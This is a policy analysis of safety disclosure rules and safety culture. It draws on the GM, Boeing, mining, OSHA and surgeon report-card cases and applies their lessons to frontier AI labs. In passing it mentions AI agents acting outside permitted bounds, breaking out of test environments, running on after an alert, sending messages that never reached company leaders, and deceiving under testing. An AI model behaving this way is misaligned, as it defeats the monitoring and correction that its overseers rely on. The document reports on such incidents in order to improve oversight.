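Companies run more tests and publish more good news when disclosure is voluntary, but people also buy products that their makers know are dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell showed that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple way to predict which. Shavell (1994) had concluded in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that sellers should have to disclose. The later result qualifies that view but doesn't make a general case for secrecy.

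The answer changes if the law also makes ignorance expensive:

| Rule | Value of testing | Value of not testing | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may hide bad results | 2.2 | 0 | Tests and hides any danger |
| It must publish every result | −0.8 | 0 | Does not test |
| It must publish, and expects a fine of 2 if it does not test | −0.8 | −2 | Tests and publishes |
| It must publish, and pays 10 if an untested product proves dangerous | −0.8 | −3 | Tests and publishes |
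| It may hide bad results, but expects to pay 8 in damages for each danger it hid | −0.2 | 0 | Does not test |

Under the last rule, the firm pays only for dangers it knew about. The threat of damages also gives a company a reason not to look for dangers if it expects juries to punish it mainly for having known about them.

A duty to test has a weakness too, because a regulator has to specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Suppose our firm can run a weaker test that costs 0.5 and finds danger with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, and customers cannot tell the difference. Even if the firm must publish the result, the weak test is worth 3.9 to it (0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 − 0.5). If the thorough test catches every danger, one product in five would be dangerous despite a published pass, and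 the firm would prefer the thorough test only if each missed danger cost it more than 23.5 in damages.

The law holds frontier developers to certain risk assessments, but they largely decide how hard to try to make a model misbehave. California exempts deception provoked by a test from its reporting requirement, which removes one reason to choose a weak test.

The model leaves out some things that matter at a lab. A lab can repair a product after a bad result, which gives it a reason to test even if it must disclose, but the model's firms cannot. The people at risk in the model are the firm's customers, who can refuse to buy, whereas Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests. The model also assumes that the state can at least sometimes find out what a firm knows, which is harder if staff have learned not to write it down.

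### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) knew that its written records could be costly in lawsuits. In 1973, GM engineer Edward Ivey estimated in a memo that deaths from fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. A GM lawyer who found the memo in 1981 thought it could be among the most damaging documents the company might ever have to hand over in a lawsuit. People burned in GM cars later used it in court, and in 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion, which a judge cut to about $1.2 billion.

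In January 2008, GM used a set of slides to tell engineers who worked on car interiors which words to avoid, including "safety", "serious", "dangerous", "defect" and "rolling sarcophagus". The slides are attached to *Consent Order* (2014), GM's settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* gives some of the replacements, such as "issue, condition, matter" for "problem" and "does not perform to design" for "defect". The slides also showed a memo that lawyers had used against DaimlerChrysler at trial.

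Some of this was good advice. "Visible crack 25mm long" is more informative than "flawed", and GM asked staff in the slides to follow up any risk they identified. But someone who has to sort hundreds of reports also needs to know which ones worried the writer. GM reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company cars and classed 34 per cent of them as containing inappropriate language. Its examples of unhelpful comments included one reporting that a fault had almost caused an accident.

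By then GM had been selling cars with a dangerous ignition switch for several years. A bump or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM at first linked the fault to 13 deaths, but its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the ignition switch recall had taken so long. He told the Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 people (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). The table draws on his testimony and on passages from his report quoted in *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, an analysis by the safety consultancy Aerossurance.

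| Who | What they knew | What they missed or did not pass on |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who chose the switch | It was below GM's specification, and he approved a stronger one in 2006 | He kept the old part number and later told investigators he had never changed the switch |
| Engineers working on the Chevrolet Cobalt, 2004–05 | The car could stall while moving | The stall also disabled the airbags |
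| Safety investigators, from 2007 | Airbags were failing to open in Cobalt crashes | The switch had changed, which explained why newer cars did better |
| Outside lawyers, by 2011 | GM might owe punitive damages, meant to punish it, for years of delay | They warned GM, but the investigation still dragged on |
| The committee that decided on recalls, December 2013 | Staff were proposing a recall | People had died, which the presentation left out |

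In 2004 and 2005, GM's engineers mistakenly regarded a stall as an inconvenience, so they debated whether a repair was worth the money. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objects that they should not have needed to know about the airbags to recognize stalling as a safety defect, since GM had already lost a court case on that question.

GM's lawyers were well placed to notice a pattern because they handled the lawsuits. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, the report's criticisms of them included that they missed the trend and did not raise important safety issues with more senior colleagues. Michael Millikin, the general counsel, told senators that he first heard of the defect in February 2014, according to Automotive Fleet. He promised to personally review every case involving a death or serious injury before GM settled it or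 went to trial.

According to Valukas's report, quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), GM's ignition switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees", and Valukas could not work out who had made the decisions. Time quotes the report's description of the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and nobody means to carry it out. Some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Aerossurance says Valukas called this belief an "urban myth". If so, a rumour about the lawyers was enough to stop them taking notes. For many meetings, there is no clear record of who attended or what they decided.

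A carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety, so in practice a company can delay the report by delaying the decision. When NHTSA (2014) announced its settlement with GM, it complained that GM's staff had met on 17 December 2013, had not agreed to report the ignition switch and had not met again until 31 January. SB 53 could lead to similar delays because it does not define "discovery".

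GM admitted it had reported too late and paid $35 million, the legal maximum and about two hours of its 2013 revenue. The law allows a penalty of up to $7,000 per vehicle, so without the cap a recall of 2.2 million cars could have cost GM more than $15 billion. The settlement's other terms probably mattered more. They bar GM from postponing a recall meeting on the grounds that it has not yet found the cause or a remedy. For a year, GM had to send the regulator a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering, whether or not anyone had called it a defect. It also had to disown the advice its training had given about word choice.

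The word list came three or four years after the original mistake, so it did not cause it. But the habit of avoiding such words may be older than the list. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that a draft bulletin to dealers said the cars could "stall", but the version GM sent out in December 2005 did not. Valukas, who was working for GM's board, found no deliberate cover-up. ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue* reports that lawyers for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt, say GM's documents contradict him.

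Reporting to the regulator did not solve the problem either. The Center for Auto Safety counted 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to the regulator for the recalled models by 2013. Some of these crashes had other causes, but someone could have searched the claims for a pattern. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the regulator looked at the airbag failures in 2007 and 2010 and decided both times that it lacked the data for a formal investigation.

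Lawsuits gave GM a reason to keep its records bland. After the company published the Valukas report, plaintiffs' lawyers searched it for evidence of negligence and found dozens of names, Claims Journal (2014) reported. But GM only learned that its ignition switch had been changed because a plaintiff's expert took two of the switches apart. If the law had protected GM from such suits, its staff might have written more frankly, but the company might have taken even longer to find the fault.

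### Protecting candid records

Other fields try to get frank records by limiting who can use them. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, an American hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved patient safety organisation. The analysis is then privileged, so with narrow exceptions, lawyers cannot obtain it or use it in court. They can still obtain the patient's medical records.

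This can harm victims. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose. The medical record shows the dose, but the privileged analysis shows that staff had complained for a year about a confusing pump. The family can question the nurse under oath, but they may not know to ask about the pump. Other patients, who might have chosen a different hospital, never hear about it.

Florida's voters rejected this kind of secrecy in 2004 by giving patients a constitutional right to see records of medical errors. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the federal privilege did not cover error records that Florida law requires hospitals to keep. If courts treated an AI privilege the same way, it would protect a lab's voluntary analysis but not a report required by law.

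It is unclear how much the privilege increases reporting by hospital staff. In 2008, most states already protected some hospital reviews of poor care, and hospital staff still left most harm unreported. But those protections varied, and staff may not have thought the events were reportable.

Aviation safety reports have only limited legal protection. The FAA generally withholds voluntary safety data from public-records requests, but a court can still order its disclosure. After a Comair jet crash killed 49 people in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal judge refused to treat pilots' reports to the airline's safety programme as privileged. A judge in an earlier case had given such reports limited protection, so pilots cannot be sure that theirs will stay confidential.

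The law handles crash investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board more sensibly. Victims suing for damages can use the investigators' factual findings but not the Board's report on the probable cause. A similar rule for AI could let courts see logs, alerts and the times of decisions while protecting an engineer's opinion of what went wrong. It would still keep some useful evidence out of court, such as a colleague's view that the accident was easy to foresee.

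SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but this does not appear to stop an injured person's lawyers from demanding them. A lab that wants more protection can put its lawyers in charge of the investigation, because American courts protect confidential communication between a company's employees and its lawyers. That protection does not cover the underlying facts.

Companies already limit what gets written down after a data breach. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often tell outside investigators to leave out recommendations, or not to write a report at all, in case a court orders the company to hand it over. The engineers who have to repair the system may then never receive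 a written account of the failure.

### What AI labs have done and what people only predict

AI labs now face similar pressure. California sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its account of the Hugging Face attack, and the state can generally use a company's own statements against it. Some direct evidence shows how labs handle sensitive records, but hardly any shows their reasons.

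| Practice | What the public record shows | What is only a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of incident reports | OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report | Engineers leave opinions out of their notes, or send them only to lawyers |
| Talk off the record | Staff at several labs discuss dangers in encrypted chats | They do so to keep evidence from courts |
| Labels that avoid a reporting duty | OpenAI classed the wiki episode as misalignment and did not disclose it until the press did | Someone chose the label for that reason |
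| Less searching for danger | No known case | Labs run fewer or weaker tests because they may have to report the results |
| Reports written for auditors | No known case | Staff improve the documents and leave the work unchanged |

OpenAI wrote "should have" in its blog post but "could have" in its technical report. Legal review might explain the difference, because "should have" comes close to admitting fault. But different people may have written the two documents, and the company did publish the franker wording.

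Staff also have non-legal reasons to avoid company systems, such as not wanting a manager to read their complaints. OpenAI's dismissals in October may now push them to talk in person, which leaves even less for an investigator to read. A company can limit this loss of records by telling employees plainly that it wants notes of safety meetings, since GM's staff seem to have assumed that their company did not. The notes should at least record who made each decision and when it takes effect.

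The evidence so far is mildly against the prediction that labs will stop looking for incidents. After July, OpenAI and Anthropic searched old logs and disclosed break-ins that outsiders had not noticed. But they did so under intense public attention and before California had sued anyone over such an incident. If the prediction is right, later searches will cover fewer logs and later reports will contain fewer admissions.

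OpenAI's incident plan separates the engineers' investigation from the legal question of whether to notify a regulator, which should make it harder to end an investigation by labeling the incident non-reportable. It would help more if engineers wrote a first account of what happened without legal review and the company kept that version. Lawyers could correct mistakes in a later draft, and a director could compare the two.

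### Reports written for an auditor

An outside auditor could check whether records match events, but audits also change what people write. Michael Power, who studies accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot judge the work itself. They instead check the system meant to control it, because that system leaves documents. Organisations then learn to produce documents that an auditor can check.

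Power thought an audit could go wrong in two ways. Staff may keep it separate from their real work, so that it changes nothing, or they may reorganise the work around whatever the auditor measures. The Nimrod's safety case is close to the first of these.

A lab could also reorganise its work around a measure. An auditor who measured only how fast staff acknowledge alerts would have rated OpenAI's run of 20 September as excellent, even though the run continued for hours after the alert. If managers' bonuses depended on that figure, they would train staff to acknowledge alerts faster.

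Power drew mainly on British companies and public services, and he offered an interpretation more than a measurement. Iliev's comparison of companies around the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold suggests that audits can change behaviour. But an accountant can compare a company's books with its bank statements, while AI auditors have few records that are as independent of the company. Raw logs are probably the closest, if the model could not edit them. An auditor who picked 20 alerts from the logs, including the one from 20 September, and checked when each run ended would have found the delay.

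## Measured effects of disclosure rules on safety and culture

To measure whether mandatory disclosure makes organisations safer, researchers need to compare those that had to disclose their safety records with similar ones that did not. Auditing a lab's records against its logs can show only whether the records are accurate. Researchers cannot yet make this comparison among AI labs, because the duties are new and cover most large developers at once. They can make it among mines, workplaces and hospitals, because some American disclosure rules started on a known date and applied to only some of these sites.

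### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. It required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, to list serious safety violations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, they also had to announce it within four business days. The mine regulator had published the same information on its website since 2000, so the rule mainly changed who was likely to see it.

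Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines under the rule with mines whose owners do not file such reports. They measured how each group changed between 2002 and 2013 and attributed the difference between those changes to the rule. Their violation data covered 2,726 mines under the rule and 23,533 others.

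Violations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent at the mines under the rule, relative to the other mines. The researchers counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled someone or kept them off work for at least a week, because workers may not report minor ones. Mines under the rule averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. The 13 per cent fall therefore means roughly one fewer injury a year for every 500 workers.

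Coal mines under the rule also produced 7.1 per cent less per hour of work than they otherwise would have, which added labour costs estimated at about 0.9 per cent of revenue. If a lab claims that a new disclosure duty has made it much safer without slowing anyone down, it is worth asking what its staff now do differently.

Minor violations, which companies did not have to publish, fell along with serious ones. This makes it less likely that inspectors went easier on companies that had to publish their violations, for instance by recording serious faults as minor. Owners did not sell their most dangerous mines to private companies any more often than before.

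The main weakness is that the rule followed a disaster, so public anger could have pushed companies with outside shareholders to improve even without the rule, while private ones felt less pressure. Christensen and colleagues checked this by looking at 2006, when fatal accidents led to a law that covered every mine, and found that the two groups had reacted alike. That makes public anger a less likely explanation, although one earlier episode cannot rule it out. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), also reports fewer violations and injuries and lower productivity.

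Pressure from shareholders may explain part of the improvement. A company's share price fell by an average of 0.4 per cent in the two days after it announced an imminent-danger order, and by 2 per cent after its first such announcement. Before the rule, similar orders posted on the regulator's website had no detectable effect on share prices. The researchers also suggest that executives paid more attention to safety because they had to certify financial reports that now contained the safety record. If so, some of the improvement came from making executives look at information the company already had, much as an internal risk report does. The study cannot separate this effect from shareholder pressure.

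### Press releases about unsafe employers

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in 29 American states, has publicised large fines more systematically since 2009. Its regional offices were supposed to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications about any employer fined at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Where the cutoff was $40,000, an employer fined $41,000 was probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but much more likely to appear in the newspaper.

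Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to find out how other employers react to the publicity. He compared later inspections of workplaces near an employer in the same sector fined just above the cutoff with inspections of workplaces near one fined just below it. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine slightly under it.

The offices followed the rule loosely. In a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) found that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Workplaces within 5 kilometres of an employer just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than those near an employer just below it, which averaged 2.36. If the extra press releases caused the whole difference, one release prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.45 ÷ 0.26), a reduction of 73 per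 cent.

The number of serious accidents seems to have fallen too. Over the next three years, inspections prompted by a death, or by an accident that hospitalised at least three workers, were 47 per cent less common around employers just above the cutoff. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is much less certain than the one for violations. Johnson found no effect on nearby workplaces in other sectors, and none when he repeated the analysis with cutoffs OSHA did not use. Both results support his conclusion that the publicity caused the change.

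*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) estimates that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. This is the study's most quoted figure and its least secure. The draft put the number at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 kilometres that OSHA had inspected. The estimate depends a good deal on how many nearby workplaces one assumes are paying attention.

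The larger weakness in applying the study to AI labs is that it mostly concerns companies that read about another company's violations. Employers named in a press release also seemed to improve, but OSHA had reinspected too few of them for Johnson to be confident.

Publicity reduced violations only where workers had some power to use it. A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at nearby workplaces in areas where unions were relatively common, but had no detectable effect where unions were weak. AI engineers rarely belong to unions, but they are expensive to replace and can often move to a competitor, so a lab might still worry about how they would react to bad publicity.

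Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared a press release more than a fine, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. California's SB 53 keeps developers' incident reports confidential, so it makes little use of this fear of publicity.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Hospitals had to take part, and the states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were.

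Early studies in New York found that care had improved dramatically, but they looked mainly at patients who had the operation. A surgeon can lower his death rate by operating better or by refusing patients who are likely to die. Adjusting the rates for how ill patients were was supposed to remove the incentive to refuse them, but a surgeon who examines a patient usually knows more about the danger than a state database records.

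Suppose, using invented numbers, that a surgeon sees 80 patients with a 2 per cent chance of dying in surgery and 20 with a 15 per cent chance. If he operates on everyone, he can expect about 4.6 deaths, a rate of 4.6 per cent. If he turns away the 20 sickest, the rate on his report card falls to 2 per cent. But if a quarter of those 20 die without the operation, total deaths rise from 4.6 to 6.6. Good risk adjustment would remove much of the apparent improvement in his rate, but he would still have a reason to refuse patients whose risks the database misses.

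*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by following elderly Americans who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on therefore did not affect who was in the study. The paper used Medicare records for 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere.

After the report cards appeared, surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania performed more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. Treatment cost more, and patients' health outcomes worsened, particularly among the sickest. According to the University of Bristol's summary, hospitals gave some severely ill patients less effective treatments that did not count towards the report cards.

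According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, the report cards also led a larger share of the sicker patients to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the harm outweighed this benefit, at least in the short run.

Dranove and colleagues cite a survey with similar results. In it, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 per cent of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill. Doctors who dislike being graded may exaggerate these effects, but the Medicare records do not depend on their opinions.

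The study's main weakness is that it covers only two states and a few years. Heart care there may have changed in other ways at the same time, and hospitals might have improved later, once poor surgeons had retrained or stopped operating.

### What these studies can say about disclosure inside a company

All three studies tested disclosure to outsiders. Shareholders, neighbours, unions and patients could react to what they read, but they would not see an engineer's report to her team lead. The studies also did not measure whether staff told their managers more, so a 13 per cent fall in mining injuries does not indicate what an internal reporting rule would achieve at a lab.

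These findings suggest that managers often have room to improve safety. The mines became safer even though the people running them learned little new about the hazards, so someone could have given safety a higher priority before. An AI lab's records may likewise contain warnings that an executive would act on if he had to sign his name to them.

Outsiders also collected most of the data. Inspectors recorded violations at mines and other workplaces, so staff there could not improve the figures by keeping quiet. An AI lab's executives depend much more on what employees choose to report.

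Gaming probably happens inside labs too, because a team lead can care as much about an executive's opinion as a surgeon does about the public's. If a lab ranked teams by how often their models broke out of a test environment, the easiest way to do well would be to avoid the hardest tests. An executive could guard against this by following every model, including those a team decided not to test, as the researchers followed every heart attack patient.

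Private figures may produce neither the benefit nor the harm. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post, draws that conclusion from two studies, including the one on New York and Pennsylvania. But that study had no comparison with private report cards, so it gives the claim little support.

None of this is strong evidence about disasters. Mining injuries are common enough to count, but the measures that prevent a broken arm do not necessarily prevent an explosion. On 20 April 2010, BP managers were visiting the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people. An AI lab with few minor incidents could likewise underestimate its risk of a major one.

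### How researchers measure safety culture

Disclosure rules might also work slowly, by changing what staff consider normal. Safety culture is hard to measure because it includes habits that people no longer notice. Most researchers therefore measure safety climate, which is employees' current shared view of how much their managers care about safety compared with output. Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980 after surveying workers at 20 Israeli factories.

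In a typical survey, employees say how strongly they agree with statements such as "My manager overlooks safety rules when we are behind schedule". Researchers check that members of each team gave similar answers before averaging them, because an average of 3 would misrepresent a team in which half the members answered 1 and half answered 5.

Interviews can help explain why people answered a survey as they did, but they reach fewer people, and someone who fears her manager may not trust the interviewer either. Auditors can check records and watch people at work, though staff may behave better while an auditor is there. An organisation that uses surveys, interviews and audits can look for contradictions between them, such as managers saying that every concern gets an answer when the records show that some don't.

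Michael Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies of workplace safety in 2009. Teams with a better average safety climate tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39. The correlation between an individual employee's view of the climate and accidents was only −0.14. Squaring these figures shows that climate is associated with about 15 per cent of the variation in accidents among teams and 2 per cent among individuals. A team's shared view seems to matter more than one member's, though averaging also removes some of the random error in individual answers.

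But a poor safety climate may well be a result of accidents as well as a cause. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies of past injuries from studies of later ones, and found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries. This is plausible, since someone who has just seen a colleague hurt will probably think less of the managers. An earlier analysis by Sharon Clarke (2006) found a dependable link only in studies that measured climate first and accidents afterwards, which is consistent with climate affecting accidents.

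Honest reporting also makes injury figures harder to compare, as it did in Edmondson's hospital units. Tahira Probst and colleagues studied 38 construction contractors in 2008 and estimated that 81 per cent of injuries went unreported at companies with a poor safety climate, compared with 47 per cent at companies with a good one. If two such companies each had 100 injuries, the one with the good climate would report 53 and the other 19. Judged by the official figures alone, injuries would appear nearly three times as common at the company with the good climate.

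An experiment Zohar reported in 2002 gives better evidence of cause. Some supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety, based on interviews with those workers. The supervisors' managers saw the feedback too. These supervisors began to discuss safety more often, while those in the comparison groups did not. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores rose.

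Zohar showed supervisors and their managers how the supervisors were behaving, rather than asking workers to change their attitudes. A lab could try something similar by telling team leads each week how quickly they answered their engineers' concerns, starting with half the teams so it can compare them with the rest.

### Boeing's rules and its employees' trust

Boeing had most of the measures that people now recommend for AI labs, so it is a useful test of whether a company can create a safety culture through rules. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, the aviation regulator, it agreed to develop a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, reducing them and checking that the remedy worked. It later added Speak Up, a programme that let employees report concerns confidentially.

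The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that led to the Delaware ruling on the company's directors also led Congress to require an independent review of its safety culture. A panel of 24 experts read more than 4,000 pages of documents, examined seven surveys, interviewed more than 250 people and visited six Boeing sites. It reported to the FAA in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

As documented, the system followed international and FAA guidance, but its procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused employees. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the organisation over safety culture. Staff did not always know their role in the system or which of several channels to use to raise a concern.

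Interviewees also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would ensure open communication without retaliation. Some of those with doubts worked in the unit that checks aircraft on the FAA's behalf, so their warnings were among the most important. Boeing had reorganised the unit to make interference harder, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

The panel showed that a reporting system can meet the official standard while the people who are supposed to use it neither understand nor trust it. It could not show that Boeing was worse than its competitors, because it had no similar review of another manufacturer, nor could it show that the confusion had caused any accident.

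In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, the cover over an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing factory workers had opened it for a repair and not put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's rules required a written record of such work, but nobody had made one, so nobody knew the bolts needed checking. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had not given its staff enough training, guidance and supervision to follow this procedure consistently.

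The FAA has since limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month, a limit it raised to 42 in October 2025. It also required Boeing to write a plan for improving quality and safety. In 2024 it issued a regulation that makes safety management systems compulsory for the main aircraft manufacturers, which have until 2027 to comply.

Boeing said that employees submitted about 500 per cent more Speak Up reports in the first two months of 2024 than in the same period a year earlier. Staff may have begun to trust the system, or the accident may have given them more to worry about. Boeing had also publicly asked them to come forward. An increase during a crisis does not show that people will keep reporting after public attention fades.

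A later FAA case suggests that the panel was right to worry about pressure. In September 2025 the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a member of the checking unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had judged not to meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The alleged events happened before most of the reforms, so they are weak evidence of how well the reforms have worked.

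### Rating AI labs from outside

No panel has published a similar study of an AI lab's staff. The closest substitutes are ratings by outside groups, which rely mainly on what companies publish. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

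The scores for speak-up culture varied much more. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, received 90 per cent. Microsoft and xAI received 75 per cent, and OpenAI 25 per cent. Most of the others got 10 per cent or less. Anthropic scored well because it promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. G42 promised anonymous reporting and prompt attention to concerns, but the assessment discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

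These scores measure what companies promise in their written frameworks. The assessment gave NVIDIA 75 per cent for risk culture, the highest of any company, partly because its framework describes making engineers aware of risk in their daily work. The score does not show whether NVIDIA's engineers would agree with that description. The assessment acknowledges that a company may do more or less than it writes down. It points out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on the model's tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share such results.

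OpenAI's framework scored 90 per cent for having an advisory committee on safety and 75 per cent for reporting risks to senior managers and the board. But in early July 2026, the company's leaders had not heard what on-call staff knew about the agents' messages. The criteria mainly gave credit for reports that OpenAI prepares before a launch, so a good score was little indication of whether news of an incident would reach its leaders.

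Ratings also become outdated. SaferAI scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Scoring each new version under the same criteria would at least show which promises a company has dropped.

A panel of outside experts graded eight companies on six subjects, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, for the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The panel used evidence that the institute had collected, mostly from public sources. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, but a company's official answers can differ from what its engineers would say privately.

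AI labs can rank differently depending on what is assessed. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent against 20, because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. The institute's index, which also considers research and published test results, ranked Google DeepMind higher. Both rankings can be reasonable, but neither shows what would happen to a Meta engineer who reported her team lead's mistake.

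### What a staff survey would have to ask

Asking staff a general question such as "Do you feel safe to speak up?" would not help much, because people who have not yet had anything awkward to raise may say yes. Loyalty is less likely to distort answers to questions about recent events, and the lab can check many of those answers against its records.

| Question to staff | What to compare the answers with |
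|---|---|
| In the past three months, did you see a model act outside its permitted bounds? Whom did you tell? | A random sample of logs, and the incident system |
| If you told nobody, was it because it seemed normal, you lacked time, you expected no action or you feared the reaction? | Differences between teams |
| After your last report, did anyone tell you what they had decided? | Dates of replies |
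| Could you stop a run tonight without asking permission? | Unannounced drills |
| Has anyone asked you to soften a written warning? | Earlier drafts |
| Do people on your team who delay a launch for safety reasons suffer for it? | Pay, promotions and departures |

The second question matters most for choosing a remedy. If engineers say the behaviour seemed normal, the lab needs better examples of what to report. If they expected no action, the lab needs to answer reports faster. A new anonymous channel would solve neither problem, but it might help engineers who feared how others would react.

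An outside organisation should collect the answers, since employees who fear retaliation are unlikely to describe it on a form that goes to their employer. It could publish results only for groups of at least ten people, so that nobody can identify one critic in a small team. It should also question people who have recently left, because those who had the worst experience may be among them. Executives should answer the same questions. If 90 per cent of them think engineers can stop a run and only 40 per cent of engineers agree, the lab has the same kind of disconnect the panel found at Boeing.

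Every survey result needs to appear with its response rate. Suppose 60 per cent of staff answer, and one in ten of those say they are afraid to report a problem. The true share of staff who are afraid could be as low as 6 per cent, if all the non-respondents feel safe, or as high as 46 per cent, if they all stayed silent out of fear.
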